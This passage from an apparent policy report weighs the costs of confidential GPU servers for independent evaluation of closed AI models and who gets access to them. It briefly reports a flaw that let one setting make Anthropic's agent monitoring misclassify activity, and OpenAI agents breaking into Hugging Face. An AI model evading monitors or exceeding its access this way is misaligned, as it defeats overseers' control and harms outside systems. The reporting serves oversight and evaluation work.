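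Public machines can still make a confidential study cheaper. A team could use its Isambard-AI hours to develop and debug its tools on an open model of similar size, then rent a confidential node only for the final experiments and the debugging that has to be done in confidential mode. If this halved the rental in the trillion-parameter budget, it would save about $114,000.

Money is a constraint for small groups, especially money to pay people. A computer allocation doesn't cover legal agreements or code review, and code review was the main bottleneck in the Gemini pilot. A foundation might get more studies done by paying for a lawyer and a few weeks of a security engineer's time than for extra GPUs.

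Researchers with a grant or an allocation of computing time would still need the model developer's consent. Anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars can rent a suitable machine today, so the lack of public studies on large closed models probably has more to do with consent and preparation than with the cost of renting.

### A shared confidential cluster

Funders could pool their money for a shared facility instead of paying for a separate machine for each study. Evaluators would book time on a few eight-GPU servers running in confidential mode at a site that developers had inspected.

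Such a facility could start with a single server. Confidential jobs currently have to stay on one node, so adding more servers would not require the expensive fast network that links an ordinary AI cluster.

A shared facility's biggest advantage would be doing the preparation once. A security review the size of NCC Group's would cost at least $100,000. Reviews for ten studies on ten different hosts could cost $1 million in total, while ten studies at one facility might need a single review and some updates. Developers and evaluators could also reuse a standard contract and a set of approved tools.

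A shared facility could also fix a weakness in the Gemini pilot. Trask and colleagues explain that outsiders can read the source code of Google's Confidential Space but cannot reproduce a build exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. The facility could publish software that anyone can rebuild and check against the attestation report, and use a verifier that does not belong to the developer.

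Sharing would also reduce idle time, because one team could use the machine while another waited for a developer to approve its code. Each switch would require a new attestation and key release, so switching is worthwhile during a delay of a day but probably not during one of ten minutes.

The main security drawback is that a single site would handle weights from several developers, which would make it a more attractive target. Because confidential mode does not rule out physical attacks, the facility would need guards, cameras and strict rules about who could open a server, and developers would want to inspect these measures themselves.

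### Renting or buying the first server

The simplest comparison between renting and buying is:

break-even hours = purchase price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly running cost)

Server prices vary with the configuration and the buyer, so this example assumes $500,000 for a server with eight B300s. It also assumes a running cost of $10 an hour, roughly half for electricity and space and half for maintenance. Verda's on-demand rate for eight confidential B300s comes to about $95 an hour, which gives:

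$500,000 ÷ ($95.34 − $10) ≈ 5,860 hours

That is about eight months of continuous use. Each extra $100,000 on the purchase price adds about 1,170 hours. Lower rental prices also make buying less attractive, as the table shows. The last row assumes that Verda's spot price for B300s is half the on-demand price.

| Rent avoided by buying | Hourly rent for eight B300s | Break-even hours | Continuous use |
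|---|---|---|---|
| Verda, on demand | $95 | 5,860 | 8 months |
| Phala, monthly terms | $68 | 8,620 | 12 months |
| Verda, spot | $48 | 13,270 | 18 months |

The formula understates the cost of buying because it counts running costs only while the server is working. The owner pays for space and a maintenance contract all year, and for much of the electricity too if the server stays on when idle. At $10 an hour, these costs come to $87,600 a year. Someone also has to update the firmware, maintain the confidential setup and help visiting teams. Half of an engineer's time, at the rate used in the earlier budgets, adds $120,000 a year.

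Over three years the total is:

$500,000 + 3 × ($87,600 + $120,000) ≈ $1.12 million

The same money would rent a node from Verda for about 11,780 hours, or 45% of the three years, so the owned server is cheaper only if it is in use at least 45% of the time. At Phala's lower rate, the threshold is 63%.

The facility could beat Verda's price with four studies like the trillion-parameter one, each occupying the node for about 3,070 hours, including idle time and repeated runs. If evaluators got only a week with each model, the facility would need 70 studies in three years to do the same. The trials published so far have almost certainly used a small fraction of that time.

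Secure hosting could raise the 45% threshold further, by 12 percentage points for every $100,000 a year spent on guards, a separate room or outside inspections. A facility could avoid part of this cost by renting space in a data center that developers already trust.

The server might also become outdated before three years were up. With a useful life of two years, it would have to be in use 55% of the time to beat Verda's current rate. If rents fell by a third, the three-year threshold would rise from 45% to 67%. Selling the old server would recover some of the money, but it is hard to predict how much.

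For evaluators, an old server's lack of memory may be a bigger problem than its lack of speed, because a slow server can still finish a benchmark overnight but can't run a model that doesn't fit in its memory. If closed models outgrow the server within a year or two, the facility will be left with a working machine that can't run the models people most want to study.

### Who should own the capacity

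OpenMined argues that secure, independent evaluation should exist as public infrastructure. A government has some advantages as the owner. It can fund a facility for years, protect the building and involve its cybersecurity agency. The UK already has most of what it would need in AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and its AIRR budget. A public owner could also keep the facility open to researchers during a GPU shortage, when commercial providers might prefer bigger customers.

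But governments are among the few organizations that might have the skill to extract secrets from a chip they hold. A US developer might trust a US agency with its weights but not a foreign one, or it might trust neither. International inspection of the site could help, but negotiating it would take time.

Foundations could move faster. A pooled fund could serve evaluators in several countries, which neither NAIRR nor AIRR's Gateway route is set up to do. It could also pay for staff and legal work as well as machines. Renting eight of Phala's B300s for a year would cost about $596,000, less than 6% of what OpenMined received for its enclave work. But foundations cannot require a developer to take part, and they can lose interest. A facility that depends on one or two donors might close just as developers began to trust it, so the donors should commit several years of funding at the start.

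For now, renting makes the most sense because nobody knows how many studies there will be. A renter can move to newer chips when the contract ends and can benefit if rents keep falling. But a frontier developer may not accept any of the companies that rent out eight confidential GPUs, and a renter could lose access to the GPUs if the shortage returned.

A long lease at one carefully chosen site would solve part of this. The funder could pay for a security review, reserve one node for a year, and buy a server only if evaluators used the node more than half the time. Before signing the lease, it should get at least one developer to agree to the site in writing. Otherwise it could spend $596,000 on a confidential machine that runs only open models, which evaluators can already study for less on ordinary hardware.

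## How scarce capacity affects which evaluators get access

Scarce confidential-computing capacity favors evaluators who can pay in advance and employ engineers to set up the machines. Developers already know many of these evaluators, so when one gets access, it is hard to tell whether its resources or its relationship with the developer mattered. The evidence so far suggests that developers decide who examines the internals of a closed frontier model. Capacity and price matter earlier, because they limit who can build the skills and track record that developers look for.

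### Two applicants for one study

Suppose two groups want to spend three months running interpretability tools on the same closed trillion-parameter model. Both plan to rent eight confidential B200s, at an estimated total cost of $393,000. One is an evaluation institute in London with 40 staff and $10 million a year, which has tested the developer's earlier models through an API. The other is a professor and two doctoral students at a US university, with four A100 GPUs and no cloud budget. Both groups are invented, but the university group's equipment is typical.

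The institute can pay for the study with about 4% of its annual budget. The university group needs a large grant, and grants have become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the share of proposals NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025. Without a grant, the university group can't do the study, though it could still afford to study a small closed model on research credits.

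If the group wins the full amount, it still has to find eight free GPUs, and the rental terms favor customers with spare cash. Phala's 30-day minimum on eight B300s costs about $49,000, even if the first test takes only two days. The institute can pay as soon as a machine becomes free, but a university may have to approve the supplier first, and by then someone else may have taken the machine. A single-GPU trial on Google Cloud or Azure requires quota, which they probably grant more readily to established customers.

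Location doesn't stop either applicant, because both can work remotely. It would matter more if a law or contract required the test data to stay in a country with no confidential-computing GPUs.

The institute employs an engineer who can build the software image, check the attestation and work with the developer's key service. The students know interpretability but have probably never done any of this. Students at less research-intensive universities may not even have used an ordinary cluster. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) describes this limited exposure around Memphis. The $160,000 budgeted for engineers would help, but few good engineers want a four-month job.

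The developer will also check each applicant's security. The institute can offer locked rooms, managed laptops and written procedures, while a university network is usually more open. GovAI suggests protecting trade secrets with a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a rival developer. A similar restriction on certain senior US bank examiners lasts a year. A permanent employee of an institute could probably accept that, but a doctoral student about to look for a first job might not.

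Finally, the developer has to agree to send its encrypted weights to the host. It might well refuse both applicants because it has never vetted the company that owns the machine. The institute can call people it has worked with at the developer, who may offer it desks and a node there. The university group has no such contacts, and developers don't seem to publish a way to apply for this kind of study.

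Free machines would save each applicant about $233,000 in rent and storage. The university group would still need the developer's consent, an acceptable security arrangement and money for engineers. The institute would still need the developer's consent, which was its main obstacle from the start.

### Who has the GPUs

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on thousands of foundation-model papers from eight major conferences between 2022 and 2024 and a survey of 229 first authors. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and most projects used one to eight. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

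The most common GPU was the A100, which predates NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode. A typical academic lab therefore can't do a trial run of a confidential study on its own equipment, even with a small public model.

These figures are rough because only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Hao and colleagues could compare some papers with their authors' survey answers, and 46% of those authors reported using more GPUs than their paper listed. Hao and colleagues also found no strong difference in GPU count between academic and industry papers, although companies dominated at the highest levels of computing power. Papers at public conferences probably omit much of the largest work inside AI companies.

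*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of US AI researchers that received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. For their most significant project, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute.

In the survey, heavy users of compute were more worried about getting enough of it, and anyone who runs a trillion-parameter model is a heavy user. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about frontier evaluations today. Allen and Taufer cite another survey, which found that by 2024 a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no cloud budget.

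Shared national computers reduce this gap but don't close it. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class in the US, made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Some of that concentration is expected because these universities do most of the research.

The differences between countries are much larger. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a global census of GPUs in public clouds, which found most of the advanced capacity in a small number of countries. Other countries had only enough to run models, or no meaningful capacity. None of the confidential machines with published locations is in Africa or South America. A researcher in Nairobi could rent one remotely, but would have to pay in dollars and could not use NAIRR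 or the UK's Gateway route, which accept only local researchers.

### Who carries out the evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimated in January that only a few hundred people at specialist nonprofits and government institutes worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinates standards among evaluators, were all in the US or the UK.

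*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who takes part in AI evaluations and who controls them. It covers 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources, and records who designed each test and who controlled the computers, data and funding. It rates only two projects as highly independent, and in both the African teams controlled the design and the resources. One of these, by the Ugandan organization Sunbird AI, used about 20 GPU-hours for its main study. Another project, IrokoBench, had to combine computing credits from five short-term sources.

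Twelve well-documented projects can't represent a continent, and Adan and colleagues count the ability to run tests as part of independence, so their result is partly true by definition. Their finding that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence is more informative.

In three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes, the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labeling answers in Kiswahili to designing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. There is also no record of Canada, a much richer country, running one, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which countries run the models.

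This division of work may affect quality. In the third joint test, which covered AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could spot errors in Kiswahili but used scoring tools that other institutes had built. Adan and colleagues caution that the records don't show whether Kenya chose this role or whether the division of work caused the scoring errors.

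### Capacity or consent?

Two explanations for unequal access lead to different predictions. One is that evaluators lack machines and money. The other is that developers' willingness to grant access, legal terms, security concerns and engineering limits matter more.

| Case | If capacity and price matter most | If developers' decisions matter most | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small closed models that fit on one GPU | Many outside studies, because rent is low | Few outside studies | One published test with private weights |
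| Large open models | Few confidential studies | Studies by groups that can get a node | GLM-5.1 on eight H200s |
| Evaluators with plenty of money | Deep access on rented machines | Deep access only on developers' terms | Deepest access inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Falling GPU rents | More studies of closed models | Little change | Too early to tell |

Price does not easily explain why there are so few studies of small closed models. One confidential H100 is cheap to rent, yet the Gemini pilot is still the only published test on private weights, and its main bottleneck was legal and review work. Part of the reason may be that evaluators care less about small models. But testing a small closed model would be a cheap way to practice for a larger one, and there is little sign that developers are offering small models for this purpose.

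The GLM-5.1 demonstration is only one case, but it is useful because a Brussels think tank ran it rather than a large laboratory. The group managed to get eight confidential GPUs once nobody had to approve the release of secret weights.

Scarce GPU capacity may not be why evaluators get their deepest access inside developers. METR could easily afford to rent several confidential nodes. It may work inside developers because they won't send their weights elsewhere, or because it learns more there. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. According to GovAI, the employee found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify the agents' activity, making Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. Nobody could have found this flaw by studying the model's weights on a rented machine.

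There is more direct evidence that developers limit evaluators' access than that scarce GPU capacity does. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January that evaluators rarely, if ever, received model internals or training data, and that developers decided what access they got. Researchers interviewed for *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* said that access to relevant models often limited their work. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI has a large budget, but renting more GPUs would not have extended that period.

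Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves will have to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Their example is a system that required every party to be online at once. Even a willing developer could reasonably postpone a study for these engineering reasons.

Capacity still matters when evaluators work inside a developer's offices. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. GovAI reports that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More people and time would have helped with the analysis, though not with access to the model.

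A developer might set low rate limits, which cap how many prompts an evaluator can send, out of caution or because paying customers and its own training runs need the same GPUs. It is hard to tell which reason applies. In a shortage, giving evaluators more access leaves fewer GPUs for those other uses, so scarcity can make the developer less willing to do it.

Evaluators also have costs besides GPUs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that the cost of large-scale API testing excludes researchers with fewer resources. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator named Canal says that testing a model's hacking ability responsibly would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One flaw costs about as much as renting eight B200s for one or two months.

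Expertise can be the obstacle even when computing is cheap. Adan and colleagues describe a Barcelona-led study of medical AI that used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The study ran on a single consumer-grade GPU. African co-authors collected images, but none designed the study or analyzed the results. The study did not involve frontier developers, but it shows that a free GPU alone would not have given the African institutions control of the evaluation.

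For closed weights, the record fits the second explanation better. The main reason for doubt is that unsuccessful requests rarely become public. If most groups never ask because they can't afford a study, we could mistake a lack of money for a lack of consent.

Over time, capacity also affects which evaluators developers trust. A group with its own GPUs can publish good work on large open models, and a developer may then give it access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. More public computing capacity could therefore widen the pool over several years, even if it didn't persuade any developer to release weights today.

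### Could confidential hardware widen access?

An evaluator's security matters a great deal when a developer gives it remote access, because anyone who steals the evaluator's password could use the same tools. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, published by Compare the Cloud, describes findings from three workshops with 39 experts. One finding was that evaluators may keep their access indefinitely after a project ends, because the field has no standard procedure for revoking it.

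A confidential VM could reduce both risks. The evaluator would receive only agreed outputs, and the developer could stop releasing the key when the project ended. The developer would still need to check the people writing the code, but it would have much less reason to inspect a university's offices and network.

The machine would still have to sit at a guarded site rather than in the university's own lab, because of the risk of physical attacks. A shared facility would work well, since most research groups could not pass a developer's inspection themselves.

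Remote work would also help people who can't move. An embedded evaluator may spend months in a developer's office, which is difficult for a professor with classes to teach or for a researcher who can't get a visa.

So far the technology has not given new evaluators access. AVERI, one of the two evaluators in the Gemini pilot, is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, helped lead all three joint tests. Choosing experienced partners for a first trial is sensible, but a later one should include a group the developer doesn't already know.

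New state laws could also make personal contacts less important. Kalkar and colleagues report that California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organizations earn a state designation as independent verifiers, although no developer has to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A designation could give an unknown group a credential to show developers. It could also add an expense that only established institutes can afford, so Kalkar and colleagues recommend scaling the requirements to an organization's size.

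### Ways to divide scarce hours

A shared facility with one confidential node that developers accepted would have to choose among applicants. The node's eight GPUs would provide 70,080 GPU-hours if they ran all year. The three-month study would use about 24,500 of those hours, so the node could fit fewer than three such studies a year, or 52 one-week studies instead.

Auctioning the GPU hours is quick and needs no committee, which suits an evaluator with a week before a model's release. But it would exclude the university group, and a bank wanting to process private records could outbid both applicants.

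NAIRR uses peer review, which considers the quality of the proposal but is slow and favors universities with staff who help write proposals. ACCESS, the NSF program that allocates time on national research computers, reduces this problem by offering several sizes of award. Allen and Taufer explain that small requests for first projects get quick approval, while large requests go through competitive review. A confidential facility could easily do the same, with a few days on one GPU as the smallest award.

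A lottery for GPU hours takes little effort to run and prevents reviewers from favoring people they know. None of the computing programs described here uses one. It would make sense only among proposals that reviewers consider sound and a developer has approved, since otherwise the hours could go to a group that can't use them.

Reserving a fifth of the node's hours for small groups would guarantee them time for ten one-week studies a year. But an NSF program that reserves money for states that receive less research funding shows the limits of doing only that. Allen and Taufer observe that leading a large computing project often requires infrastructure and administrative staff that universities in those states are still building, so their researchers may find it easier to join projects than to lead them. Small groups should therefore get an engineer's help along with their reserved hours.

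The facility would also need a clear rule for who qualifies. AI developers face a similar problem when they set aside compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. A group's size and prior use of the facility are much easier to check.

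If GPU hours were allocated by risk, they would go to studies of the models that could do the most harm. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators already choose what to study partly by expected risk and partly by what they will learn. Nobody knows the risk precisely before the study, and large new models would usually come first. The established institutes would probably get most of those hours, because developers already trust them with such models.

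A mixture of allocation rules would work better than any single rule. The facility could award one three-month study a year by peer review and reserve a fifth of its hours for groups that had never used it. That would leave about 31,500 GPU-hours, or 23 weeks on the whole node, for urgent tests and maintenance. Reviewers could use a lottery to choose between two good proposals they couldn't rank. The university group from the example would have a realistic chance of getting one of the reserved weeks and producing a first result to show a developer.
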